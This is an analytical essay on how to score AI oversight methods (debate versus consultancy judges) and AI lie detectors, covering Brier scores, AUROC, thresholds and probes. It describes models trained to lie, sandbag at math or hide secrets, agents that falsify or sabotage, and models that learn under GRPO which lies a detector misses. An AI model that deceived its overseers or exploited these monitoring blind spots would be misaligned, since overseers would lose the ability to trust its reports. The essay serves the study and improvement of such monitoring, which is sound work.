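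| | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% | 0.272 | 0.231 |
| Consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% | 0.266 | 0.335 |

Debate comes out ahead on both metrics, but they differ widely on how much harm consultancy does. By accuracy it looks almost harmless, since 85 verdicts went from right to wrong and 79 from wrong to right, a net loss of only six right answers out of 448. The Brier score, however, got worse by a quarter. After consultancy the judges did much worse than 0.25, the score they would have got by always giving a confidence of 50.

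Their Brier score rose by 0.069, almost entirely because their confidence matched the truth less well than before. Judges who are right 60% of the time and always give a confidence of 60% have a Brier score of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.240. The same calculation at 61.4% gives 0.237, so the loss of accuracy explains only about 0.003 of the increase. For debate, more right answers explain 0.023 of the 0.041 improvement, and confidence that matched the truth better explains the other 0.018.

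Under consultancy, mainstream judges' accuracy fell from 63.4% to about 56%, while skeptics' accuracy rose from 59.3% to 64.3%. These changes nearly cancelled out, so overall accuracy would not have shown the harm, though accuracy by group would have shown some of it.

The comparison between the two methods is imperfect because the debates came second and used selected judges. Rahman and colleagues picked 51 of the 68 judges, favoring people who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. These judges started with about the same accuracy and Brier score as in the consultancy sessions, so they probably didn't know more about the claims, but they may have been better at weighing arguments. This could inflate debate's lead, but it can't explain why judges got worse during consultancy.

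### When the judge agrees too easily

Accuracy has another weakness when the AI is usually right, because a judge can then score well by agreeing with it. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind encountered this problem in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), which used language models as judges on nine tasks. Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task when the experimenters assigned the sides. When the AI could choose its answer, judges were at least as accurate overall with open consultancy as with debate. But when the AI chose a wrong answer, judges noticed the error much more often in debate.

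Debate can score lower than consultancy on accuracy but higher on balanced accuracy, as an invented example shows. Suppose the AI is right on 88 questions out of 100. A judge in consultancy accepts 84 of the right answers and rejects 2 of the 12 wrong ones, for an accuracy of 86%. A judge in debate accepts 77 of the right answers and rejects 6 of the wrong ones, for an accuracy of 83%. Balanced accuracy is 56% for consultancy and 69% for debate.

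Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, score judges by macro-F1 instead of accuracy. A stronger model, the proposer, solves a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. In consultancy, only the proposer defends the solution. In their version of debate, a critic also reviews it and may agree or disagree. Elasky and colleagues argue that consultancy pushes judges toward agreeing with the proposer, which accuracy would reward.

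Their appendix also gives the judges' error rates, from which we can work out plain accuracy.

| Stronger model / judge | Accuracy, consultancy | Accuracy, debate | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in macro-F1 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 80.5% | 87.9% | +7.4 | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 80.8% | 91.7% | +10.9 | +14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 69.7% | 80.7% | +11.0 | +15.7 |
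| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 81.9% | 83.1% | +1.2 | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 76.4% | 77.6% | +1.2 | −0.2 |

Scoring the judge by accuracy would have led to the same conclusion. Debate clearly helps in the first three pairings and makes little difference in the other two. The sign differs only in the last row, where both changes are small enough to be noise.

Macro-F1 makes the gains look larger because it gives incorrect solutions half the weight even though they are a minority, and most of the improvement was on those solutions. In the first three pairings, debate reduced false endorsements, in which the judge accepts an incorrect solution, by 7.3, 10.0 and 9.2 percentage points as a share of all verdicts. As a share of incorrect solutions, false endorsements fell from about 61% to 33% for Qwen, 49% to 22% for Gemini and 70% to 47% for Opus. Accuracy rose by only 7 points for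 Qwen because only a quarter of the solutions were incorrect.

A real reversal appears when we add a condition in which the judge sees only the solution, without any arguments. These are the results for the Opus pairing on 119 puzzles, 47 of which the proposer got wrong.

| | Bare solution | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| False endorsements | 19 | 33 | 22 |
| False rejections | 25 | 3 | 1 |
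| Accuracy | 63% | 70% | 81% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.77 |

Hearing the proposer's defense improves the judge's accuracy, makes no difference to its macro-F1, and greatly increases its false endorsements. The defense helps the judge recognize correct solutions, but it also makes incorrect ones more convincing. The same pattern holds for Gemini, with fewer total mistakes but more false endorsements under consultancy than with the bare solution.

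Elasky and colleagues consider false endorsements the more serious error when the verdicts serve as rewards in training. Rewarding a bad solution teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a good one only withholds a reward. That seems right, but a judge that rejected everything would never make a false endorsement, so the relative cost of the two errors still matters. From the counts above, the consultant's defense does more harm than good if a false endorsement is more than about 1.6 times as bad as a false rejection. Debate beats the bare solution unless it is more than eight times as bad. (With so few puzzles, both figures are rough.)

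Whether an effect is statistically significant can also depend on the metric. When Elasky and colleagues gave the Qwen3-4B judge two independent consultants instead of one, macro-F1 fell by 5.6 points (p = 0.003), while accuracy fell by 2.4 points (p = 0.087).

The details of the set-up, though, affected debate's lead over consultancy at least as much as the metric did. In the larger Qwen pairing, a simpler prompt for the judge cut debate's macro-F1 gain from 14.0 points to 7.3. Replacing the judge with the 122B model cut it to 3.3, and making both changes cut it to 1.9, which is not statistically significant. The gain shrank because the judge's score in consultancy rose, while its score in debates stayed between 0.83 and 0.85.

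### Should the score measure the judge or the AI's incentives?

*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) argues that measuring the judge's correctness is a mistake. Its example is a hypothetical method called OpenTrust, in which the AI picks an answer and the judge always believes it. On a sample of grade-school math problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90% of the time, so the judge's accuracy under OpenTrust would have been above 90%. But OpenTrust provides no oversight, because the judge would have believed a lie just as readily.

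Their alternative is the agent score difference, which measures how much better the AI does by arguing for the truth:

agent score difference = ln p(true) − ln p(false).

Here p(true) is the probability the judge assigns to the true answer after the AI has argued for it, and p(false) is the probability the judge assigns to the false answer after the AI has argued for the false answer. The two probabilities come from separate conversations, so they need not add up to 1. OpenTrust gets a score difference of zero because both probabilities are 1.

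Consider two invented oversight methods.

| | Method 1 | Method 2 |
|---|---|---|
| p(true) | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| p(false) | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Judge's accuracy | 100% | 50% |
| Judge's Brier score | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Agent score difference | 0.75 | 2.20 |

Under method 1, the judge always favors the true answer, giving it a probability of 0.95 when the AI argues for it and 0.55 when the AI argues against it. Under method 2, the judge rejects the lie but also narrowly rejects the truth when the AI argues for it, so half of the verdicts are wrong. Method 1 does better on accuracy and the Brier score, but method 2 does better on the score difference, because the judge gives the AI's answer nine times as much probability when the AI is honest as when it lies, compared with about twice as much under method 1.

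Which method is better depends on whether people will use the judge's verdicts or the AI's answers. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest a simple model of how an AI might respond to incentives, in which the odds that it argues for the truth grow exponentially with the score difference. At their default setting, the AI would be truthful 68% of the time under method 1 and 90% of the time under method 2. Method 2 is therefore better for training an AI whose answers people will rely on. But the judge's verdicts under method 2 would be wrong 90% of the time, because the judge doesn't believe the AI when it is honest. Under method 1, the verdicts would always be right, however often the AI lied.

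The score difference also depends on the choice of scoring rule. To avoid infinite values, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues replace the logarithms with Brier scores in their experiments. Their formula simplifies to 2 × (p(true) − p(false)), which is 1.0 for method 1 and 0.8 for method 2, so the ranking flips. The logarithmic version changes greatly when a lie earns 0.05 instead of 0.45, while the Brier version depends only on the gap between the two probabilities. If the purpose is to measure an incentive, the natural choice is the reward the AI will receive in training.

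The score difference can also reward overconfident judges. When both debaters speak at the same time, the judge sees the same transcript whichever side the AI takes. The two probabilities then add up to 1, and the score difference becomes the judge's log odds on the true answer, ln(p/(1 − p)). Suppose a judge is right 70% of the time. If it always gives its chosen answer a probability of 0.7, the average score difference is 0.34. If it always gives that answer 0.99, the average rises to 1.84, although its Brier score worsens from 0.21 to 0.29. The score difference is therefore not a proper scoring rule for the judge, in the sense used earlier. A method that made judges as overconfident as Rahman and colleagues found under consultancy could get a higher average score difference as a result, provided the judges were still right more often than wrong.

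In practice, the two approaches have agreed so far. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tested several methods on 100 grade-school math problems, with GPT-4o mini as the only judge. In one of these methods, "propaganda", the judge hears one argument for one side and can't ask questions.

| | Agent score difference | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| Debate (four versions) | 1.37 to 1.42 | −0.16 to −0.14 |
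| Judge alone | 1.24 | −0.24 |
| Propaganda | 1.23 | −0.34 |
| Consultancy (four versions) | 0.28 to 0.37 | −0.63 to −0.55 |

Both columns use Brier scores, with higher numbers better, and both give the same order. They differ on propaganda, which is as good as no argument by the score difference but clearly worse by the judge's score. The test is small and relies on models that lie convincingly when prompted to. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues point out that an average can hide rare disasters, and suggest looking at the worst cases as well.

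Their objection to accuracy applies well to a newer method. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) let two AI advisers work through their disagreement and change their answers, instead of defending fixed positions. On 620 expert-level questions where exactly one adviser had started with the right answer, judges were right 62.1% of the time on average, compared with 49.2% after a debate. But when the advisers reached a consensus, a GPT-4o mini judge accepted it in 605 of 607 cases. The 62.1% therefore mostly measures how often the advisers settle on the truth. Jiang and colleagues openly assume that the advisers reason reliably. If two advisers agreed on a lie, this judge would almost certainly accept it, and measuring accuracy with honest advisers would not reveal this.

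### Performance gap recovered

Weak-to-strong training raises a similar problem of measurement. Researchers train a strong model on labels from a weaker one, to imitate humans supervising an AI more capable than themselves. Burns and colleagues, who introduced this set-up at OpenAI in 2023, summarized the results as the performance gap recovered:

(strong model's score with weak labels − weak model's score) / (ceiling − weak model's score),

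where the ceiling is the strong model's score when it trains on correct labels. Suppose that the weak model scores 60, the strong model scores 66 after training on its labels, and the ceiling is 70. The gap recovered is 6/10, or 60%. If the weak model scores 68 and the strong one 69.5, with the same ceiling, the gap recovered is 1.5/2, or 75%. The second result looks better, although the improvement is only a quarter as large.

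The second result is also much less certain, because measurement errors change the result more when the gap is small. If the strong model's score could be off by one point in either direction, the first result could be anywhere from 50% to 70%, and the second anywhere from 25% to 125%.

The same thing happens if we apply the formula to debate. In the Qwen experiments by Elasky and colleagues, the 35B judge had a macro-F1 of 0.661 on bare solutions and the 122B judge had 0.801, which we can treat as the ceiling. With a debate, the 35B judge reached 0.833, recovering 123% of the gap. With the simpler prompt, the 35B judge had 0.746 on bare solutions and 0.847 with a debate, while the 122B judge had 0.788, so debate recovered 240% of the gap. The percentage nearly doubled even though debate's improvement shrank from 0.172 to 0.101, because the simpler prompt narrowed the gap between the two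 judges from 0.140 to 0.042.

A very weak starting point can also make a method look better than it is. In the study by Jiang and colleagues, judges were right 19.6% of the time without help and 49.2% of the time with debate. The better adviser in each pair was right 64.6% of the time, so debate closed 66% of the gap between the unaided judges and the better adviser. Exactly one adviser was right on every question, so a judge who tossed a coin between the two would be right half of the time and close 68% of the gap.

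For these reasons, the raw scores are more informative than the percentage. The formula is useful for comparing methods that share a weak model and a ceiling, but in that case it ranks them the same way the raw scores do.

### Can a judge's probabilities carry over to new tasks?

The Brier score and the agent score difference both use the judge's probabilities, so they are only as informative as those probabilities. Developers can correct a judge's calibration with labelled examples, but they often have labels for one kind of task and want to use the judge on another.

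In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) tested how well such corrections work when they are fitted on one task and applied to another. Thirteen language models gave a probability that another model's answer was correct, on eight kinds of task from math to summarization. Most of the judges were small, and in the main experiment their average Brier score was 0.414, far worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always answering 50%. The test covered 1,176 combinations of judge, answering model and pair of tasks.

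One question was whether the accuracy gap between two tasks could predict when a correction would fail. The accuracy gap is the difference in the share of correct answers between the tasks, not the judge's own accuracy. The idea is plausible because a correction fitted on a task where most answers are right might fail on one where most are wrong.

The accuracy gap was a poor predictor of the change in Brier score. With Platt scaling, a standard correction that fits an S-shaped curve, the correlation between the two was 0.25 (95% interval −0.09 to 0.55). With answers from a second model, it fell to 0.09. If Afrin and Shihab had calculated the gap from the same labels they used to measure the outcome, they would have got 0.44, so reusing data this way could have made the gap look like a much better predictor than it is.

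The accuracy gap can be zero even when a judge's probabilities are badly calibrated. Suppose a judge gives half of the answers a 0.25 probability of being correct and the other half 0.75. On one task, these probabilities are perfectly calibrated, so half of all answers are correct. On another task, 75% of the answers given 0.25 are correct, but only 25% of those given 0.75 are. Half of all answers are still correct, so the accuracy gap is zero, but every probability is off by 0.5.

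Just 16 labels from the new task helped much more. Afrin and Shihab used them to fit temperature scaling, a one-parameter correction that makes all probabilities more or less extreme. It made the Brier score worse in 9% of cases, compared with 34% for Platt scaling carried over from another task. The one frontier model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, started with a better Brier score of 0.232. Corrections from other tasks made that score worse on average, but 16 labels from the new task still improved it.

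Decisions could get worse even when the Brier score improved. Afrin and Shihab also considered a user who accepts an answer when the judge gives it a probability of at least 0.5 and otherwise declines it at a fixed loss. Platt scaling fitted on the other tasks pushed many probabilities below 0.5, so the share of answers accepted fell from 74% to 37% and the expected loss rose from 0.507 to 0.728. This can happen because the Brier score averages over users with every possible ratio of losses, while this user has one fixed ratio.

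## When is a lie detector good enough to use?

A lie detector can have a higher AUROC than another and still catch far fewer lies at the threshold people would use. Suppose a team tests two detectors, X and Y, on the same replies and gets these results.

| | Lies caught at 1% FPR | Lies caught at 10% FPR | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 20% | 90% | 0.906 |
| Y | 70% | 75% | 0.856 |

To calculate the AUROC, join the measured points with straight lines, starting at (0, 0), where the detector flags nothing, and ending at (1, 1), where it flags everything. The area under each line is its width times its average height:

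X: 0.01 × 0.10 + 0.09 × 0.55 + 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.906

Y: 0.01 × 0.35 + 0.09 × 0.725 + 0.90 × 0.875 = 0.856

Most of both totals comes from the last term, which covers thresholds that wrongly flag 10% to 100% of honest replies. The two curves cross at a false positive rate of about 8%. Y leads below that rate, but X's lead in the last term is large enough to outweigh it.

### When lies are rare

Suppose a company monitors 100,000 replies, of which 100 are lies. Even a detector with an FPR of 1% would falsely flag 999 of the 99,900 honest replies.

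| | Lies caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| X at 1% FPR | 20 | 999 | 2.0% |
| Y at 1% FPR | 70 | 999 | 6.5% |
| X at 10% FPR | 90 | 9,990 | 0.9% |
| Y at 10% FPR | 75 | 9,990 | 0.7% |

Accuracy doesn't help us choose between them. A detector that never flags anything is 99.9% accurate here, while Y is 99.0% accurate at an FPR of 1%.

The odds that a flagged reply is a lie are the odds before the flag multiplied by TPR/FPR. For Y at the strict threshold, that is (100/99,900) × 70, or about 1 to 14. For half the flags to be correct, TPR/FPR would have to be 999. A detector that catches 70% of lies would therefore need an FPR of 0.07%, or about one false alarm in 1,400 honest replies. A benchmark with a few hundred honest replies is too small to show whether a detector achieves this.

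Whether a precision of 6.5% is good enough depends on what happens after a flag. If a person reads each flagged reply, Y's user reads about 15 replies for every lie found and X's user about 51, compared with 1,000 for someone who reads replies at random. That could be a good use of an investigator's time. But if each flag shuts down a service, 14 of every 15 shutdowns will be mistakes, even with Y. (The exact trade-off depends on how bad a missed lie is compared with a false alarm.)

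*AgentDecept* (2026) tested probes on AI agents that use software tools under pressure. A probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979. With a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, it caught 56.8% of the runs in which the agent had falsified something. At 1%, it caught only 18.9%. These false positive rates are per turn, so longer runs are more likely to trigger a false alarm. If honest runs have 20 turns and each turn has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, 18% of those runs will trigger at least one.

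A detector can have a high AUROC and still catch few or no lies at a low false positive rate. Suppose the highest-scoring 1% of honest replies all score above every lie, and every lie scores above the other 99%. The AUROC is then 0.99, but the detector catches no lies at any false positive rate below 1%. This case is extreme, but it shows that an AUROC of 0.99 or less doesn't guarantee that a detector will catch any lies at such rates.

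One remedy is to give more weight to the part of the curve that people will use. *Beyond Easy Wins* (Ayoobi, Shahriar and Mukherjee, 2025) does this for detectors of AI-written text, where a false alarm might mean accusing an honest student of cheating. Its weighted AUROC averages TPR across the curve, halving the weight with every five-point rise in FPR. On this metric, Y scores 0.68 and X scores 0.54, which reverses their order. Choosing how fast the weight falls means judging which false alarm rates are tolerable. For the company with 100 lies in 100,000 replies, halving it every five points still gives far too much weight to high false alarm rates.

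Many studies rank detectors by AUROC alone. In its main comparison, *DECOR* (Cai, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.935 for a new method of finding deception in text and 0.931 for its closest rival. X's AUROC lead over Y is more than ten times as large, yet Y is still much better at an FPR of 1%. The new method may well beat its rival at strict thresholds too, but we can't tell from the AUROCs.

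### Precision-recall curves or ROC curves?

A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall (the TPR) across all thresholds. The area under it, the AUPRC, is the average precision over all levels of recall. Many researchers prefer AUPRC to AUROC when positive cases are rare.

Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) make the classic argument in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*. They think ROC plots mislead readers when positives are rare because people misread specificity, the share of negatives that a classifier correctly classifies as negative. A specificity of 99% produces the 999 false alarms above, even though it sounds excellent. *Evaluating Link Prediction Methods* (2015) gives a more extreme example, in which software predicts new connections in a network with millions of members. Almost every possible connection is a negative case, so precision can be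 tiny even when the AUROC is 0.99.

Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) reply in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* that this misinterprets the difference between the two curves. They defend the ROC curve as robust when one class is rare. The mix of lies and honest replies affects precision but not TPR or FPR, so changing the mix changes the AUPRC but not the ROC curve.

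For X and Y, the areas under the curves are as follows.

| Share of lies in the test set | AUPRC of X | AUPRC of Y |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.895 | 0.896 |
| 0.1% | 0.012 | 0.047 |

X and Y have nearly the same AUPRC on a balanced test set, but when one reply in a thousand is a lie, Y's AUPRC is four times X's. Each detector is the same in both rows, so the change comes from the proportion of lies. Lie-detection benchmarks are often close to balanced, and an AUPRC from a balanced benchmark is weak evidence of how well a detector would work for a company whose models seldom lie.

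*Resolving power* (2023) cites a 2006 proof by Davis and Goadrich that each ROC curve corresponds to exactly one precision-recall curve for a given test set. If one detector's curve is better throughout, AUROC and AUPRC rank the two detectors the same way. If the curves cross, the rankings can differ, and AUPRC then favors the detector that does better at low FPRs, which is an advantage for monitoring. But the measured precision-recall curve is an imprecise estimate of the true one when the sample is small and positives are rare, which is when people want to use it.

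McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject the general claim that AUPRC is better than AUROC when positives are rare. They also show that AUPRC can favor improvements in groups where positives are more common. For example, if a model lies often in role-play and seldom in software work, AUPRC might favor a lie detector that improved on role-play, even if the lies about software were the dangerous ones.

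Saito and Rehmsmeier are right that an ROC curve makes it easy to overlook how many false alarms there will be. A team can solve this by using the TPR and FPR at its chosen threshold to calculate the precision for any base rate it expects, as in the table for X and Y. It doesn't need the area under either curve, or a test set in which only one reply in a thousand is a lie.

### Two probes with the same AUROC

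Cooney and colleagues tested their four detectors on two kinds of lie. The first kind came from 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. The team gave each model trivia questions it could answer correctly, along with one of 128 system prompts, half of which encouraged honesty and half lying. All four detectors tended to do better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71.

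The second kind came from 13 models the team trained to lie, all based on two similar Qwen models with 27 billion parameters. One type, for example, believes the user is a woman and uses feminine word endings when it translates a sentence into French, but says no when the user asks whether it knows their gender. Others secretly underperform at math or make up academic citations. The team kept only the lies in which the model's written reasoning showed that it knew the truth.

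The reasoning can therefore reveal the lie, and the detector that uses it did best, with a median balanced accuracy of 0.82. Cooney and colleagues warn that this result is partly an artefact of how they selected the lies. The other three detectors don't use the reasoning. The Apollo probe, described in the first section, uses the model's activations during the reply. The Did-You-Lie probe uses the activations at the model's yes-or-no answer when it is asked afterwards whether it lied. The third detector uses the pattern of probabilities in the model's answers to 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions.

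| | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained liars | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained liars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

On the trained liars, the Apollo and Did-You-Lie probes tie on AUROC, but Did-You-Lie has much higher balanced accuracy. If both probes had flagged exactly 1% of honest replies, these balanced accuracies would mean that Apollo caught 5% of lies and Did-You-Lie caught 31%. But the thresholds were set on Alpaca's ordinary instructions, so the false positive rate may not stay at 1% when an auditor asks a model about its secrets.

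### When a threshold moves to new data

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a probe's scores for honest replies in ordinary chat follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so a threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of them. In an audit, lies' scores have the same spread as those of honest replies but are 0.95 higher on average, which gives an AUROC of 0.75. The audit questions may also shift all scores up or down, perhaps because the probe reacts to any conversation about the model itself.

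| Scores in the audit compared with chat | FPR | TPR | Balanced accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point lower | 0.04% | 0.9% | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| No shift | 1% | 8.4% | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| 1 point higher | 9% | 35% | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| 2 points higher | 37% | 73% | 0.68 | 0.75 |

The probe ranks replies equally well in every row, but its balanced accuracy ranges from chance level to 0.68. Both 0.52 and 0.65 fall within this range, so different thresholds alone could explain the whole gap between Apollo and Did-You-Lie. The last row has the best balanced accuracy, but the probe would be unusable for monitoring at that threshold because it would raise about 37,000 false alarms in 100,000 replies. Even with no shift, the probe would miss more than 90% of lies, so an AUROC of 0.75 is often too low for a strict threshold.

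Did-You-Lie might instead be like detector Y and catch many lies at a low FPR. Balanced accuracy alone can't distinguish these explanations, but balanced accuracy and the TPR together can, because FPR = TPR + 1 − 2 × balanced accuracy. Cooney and colleagues chart the TPR next to the other two metrics. Did-You-Lie's threshold might also plausibly transfer better because the team asked "did you lie?" after the Alpaca replies too, so the probe always reads an answer to the same question.

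A further test suggests that thresholds don't explain the whole difference. The team took a Qwen model without the special training and told it to keep the user's gender secret. Apollo still did badly, with an AUROC of 0.68 and a balanced accuracy of 0.50. Did-You-Lie had an AUROC between 0.90 and 0.93 and a balanced accuracy of 0.85. Apollo seems to miss this kind of lie however it arises, while Did-You-Lie seems to lose its advantage when training produces the lie. The two probes tie on AUROC for the trained liars, so that score alone would not have shown this.

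Even a small mistake in setting a threshold can change a headline result. The Apollo probe follows a 2025 design by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. According to Cooney and colleagues, the original study reported a TPR of at least 96% at an FPR of 1%. When they rebuilt the probe, they could reproduce this result only by following the released code, which appeared to differ from the described method. The probe scores a reply by averaging its token scores, so the threshold should be the level that 1% of those averages exceed. The code instead pooled the token scores from all the replies and used the level that 1% of them exceeded. With the threshold corrected, the TPR on a set of role-played lies fell from 96% to 73.2%.

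After the correction, the same probe misses nearly seven times as many lies. The correction moves only the threshold and leaves the scores unchanged, so it doesn't change the AUROC. The TPR fell, so the original threshold must have been too low, and the true FPR was presumably above 1%. Pooling tokens across replies can set the threshold too low when replies differ in length. Suppose that 98 honest replies have 200 tokens each, and two with very high scores have 10 each. Those two are 2% of the replies but only 0.1% of the tokens, so they hardly affect a threshold based on tokens.

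The best protection is to set the threshold on data similar to what the detector will be used on, then measure the FPR again on fresh examples. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) does this for detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. It sets the threshold on 200 curated prompts in one condition and on real users' prompts in the other, and in both it reports the detector's actual FPR on new prompts of the same kind. With only 200 prompts, a threshold set for a 1% FPR depends on the two or three highest scores, so the actual FPR is likely to differ somewhat from 1% even when the new data are similar.

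Probes can do well at strict thresholds. *Telling FIBS* (2026) compared several ways of detecting sabotage by AI agents, all at an FPR of 1%. For each agent, the best probe flagged more of the steps after the sabotage began than either a separate monitoring model or the agent's own reports. The largest gap was on a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters, where the probe's share of flagged steps was 25 to 28 percentage points higher than the monitoring model's. This result is more useful than an AUROC for someone choosing a monitor, although it assumes that the FPR will stay at 1% in use.

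### Catching lies and clearing a model

Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The weak hope is that a detector will be one useful tool among several in an audit, which requires only a moderate signal. The strong hope is that a detector will support confident claims about what a model believes, such as that there is less than a 5% chance the model has a certain hidden goal. They conclude that the weak hope is plausible but the strong hope is well out of reach.

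Some arithmetic shows how far away the strong hope is. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is lying when it denies having a hidden goal, and the detector doesn't flag the denial. If the detector catches 31% of lies at an FPR of 1%, the chance of a lie falls only to

(0.2 × 0.69) / (0.2 × 0.69 + 0.8 × 0.99) = 15%.

To bring it below 5%, the detector would have to catch more than 79% of lies at the same false positive rate. Asking the question many times might not help, because a detector that misses a lie once may miss it every time for the same reason.

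This auditor is relying on the absence of a flag, so the TPR matters more here than precision, which matters most when a flag leads to an accusation. Detector Y is good enough for the company that wants to find some lies among many replies, but even with no flag, this auditor would still face a 7% chance of a lie.

### What AUROC is good for

Researchers who choose AUROC often want to ignore the threshold. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, published by Anthropic, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight families of models in 12 settings. They fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 models to detect lies, using half of the lie types, and tested them on the other half. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types they were trained on, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on the others, barely better than prompting the same models without fine-tuning.

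They chose AUROC over accuracy because a detector with badly calibrated probabilities could have poor accuracy at a given threshold even if it ranked the replies well. That was a good choice for their question. With accuracy alone, a skeptic could have blamed the drop on a threshold that no longer suited the new lies. AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, so the detectors really did get worse at telling the new lies from honest replies. (The labels are less certain than the metric, since about a quarter of them changed on a second check.)

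But the study doesn't show whether these detectors are good enough to use. A detector with an AUROC of 0.95 may still perform like X, and one with an AUROC of 0.75 isn't necessarily useless at a strict threshold. In principle, the second detector could catch up to 76% of lies at an FPR of 1%, if those lies scored above nearly every honest reply and the rest scored below all of them. Real detectors seldom have a curve like this, but one that recognized one type of lie perfectly and missed all the others would have something like it, and could be well worth having.

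In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) use AUROC to study how models represent lies internally. They trained probes on one set of lies and tested them on four others, using activations from an early and a deeper layer of Mistral Small. They also reported recall at a threshold of 0.5. These are the results for their baseline probe, a logistic regression.

| Type of lie | AUROC, early layer | AUROC, deeper layer | Recall, early layer | Recall, deeper layer |
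|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims about being human or an AI | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Secret about the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Wrong answers in a harmful context | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.96 | 0.76 |
| Denials of hazardous knowledge | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

The third row shows how misleading recall can be without the FPR. At the deeper layer, the probe caught 76% of the lies, but it also flagged at least 59% of the honest replies. This minimum follows from the AUROC of 0.31. Every lie the probe caught scored above every honest reply it did not flag, so the AUROC must be at least TPR × (1 − FPR).

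The metrics can also disagree about which layer is better. On the gender secret, the AUROC of Truth2D, another of their probes, rose from 0.41 to 0.61 at the deeper layer, while its recall fell from 0.06 to zero. The deeper layer contained more usable information about the lie, but the probe's threshold was in the wrong place to detect it. AUROC is the more relevant metric for a study of representations.

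The last row is the strongest argument for AUROC. An AUROC of 0.13 or 0.14 is so far below 0.5 that the activations must contain information about these lies, and reversing the probe's scores would raise it to about 0.86. With only the near-zero recall, a reader might conclude that the activations contain no such information. Moustafa and colleagues infer that the model represents a denial of hazardous knowledge in roughly the opposite way from a simple fabrication. This finding about the model is interesting, but it is little help to someone running the monitor, who wouldn't know to reverse the scores without labelled examples of the new lies. Moustafa and colleagues accept that a detector in use needs a strict limit on its FPR, and they leave that to future work.

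AUROC also depends on which honest replies are in the comparison. In *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested one standard probe on ten sets of lies from the same model. Its AUROC was 0.984 when the prompt told the model to convince the user of something false, but 0.374 on a set in which the model lied about known facts under pressure. A probe aimed at that kind of pressure scored 0.697 on that second set. They picked the best targeted probe for each set after testing all of them on it, so this probably overstates the improvement a user could expect. With scores this varied, a probe's AUROC means little unless the test data resemble the intended use.

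### Lie detectors in training

A developer might also use a lie detector to choose training data. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) studies this in preference training, where a model learns from people's choices between pairs of replies. The dataset has about 65,000 questions, each with a truthful and a deceptive reply. In one question, a finance chief asks an AI-powered app whether anything unusual has happened recently, and the deceptive reply hides that the app recommended unsuitable content to children.

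Careful reviewers would spot the lie, but they are expensive, and cheap reviewers prefer it to the truth. The detector therefore decides which replies go to the careful reviewers. Cundy and Gleave simulated the reviewers' choices with fixed rewards of 1 for a truthful reply, 2 for a lie that the detector misses and −1 for a lie that it catches. If the detector catches a share T of lies, the average reward for a lie is

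2(1 − T) − T = 2 − 3T,

which is less than the reward for the truth whenever T is above one third. This suggests that even a mediocre detector would make honesty the better policy.

In practice, the detector needed a much higher TPR. Cundy and Gleave used a reinforcement learning method called GRPO, in which the model writes several replies to each question and learns from the ones that score best. When the detector's TPR was below about 75%, the trained model lied in more than 85% of its replies. In one comparison on 100 questions, a model trained with a 95% TPR lied 8% of the time and one trained with a 57% TPR lied 93% of the time. The average reward is a poor guide because the model can try different lies and learn which kinds the detector misses. DPO leaves less room for this search because it learns from fixed pairs of replies, and models trained with it lied less than 25% of the time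 at realistic TPRs.

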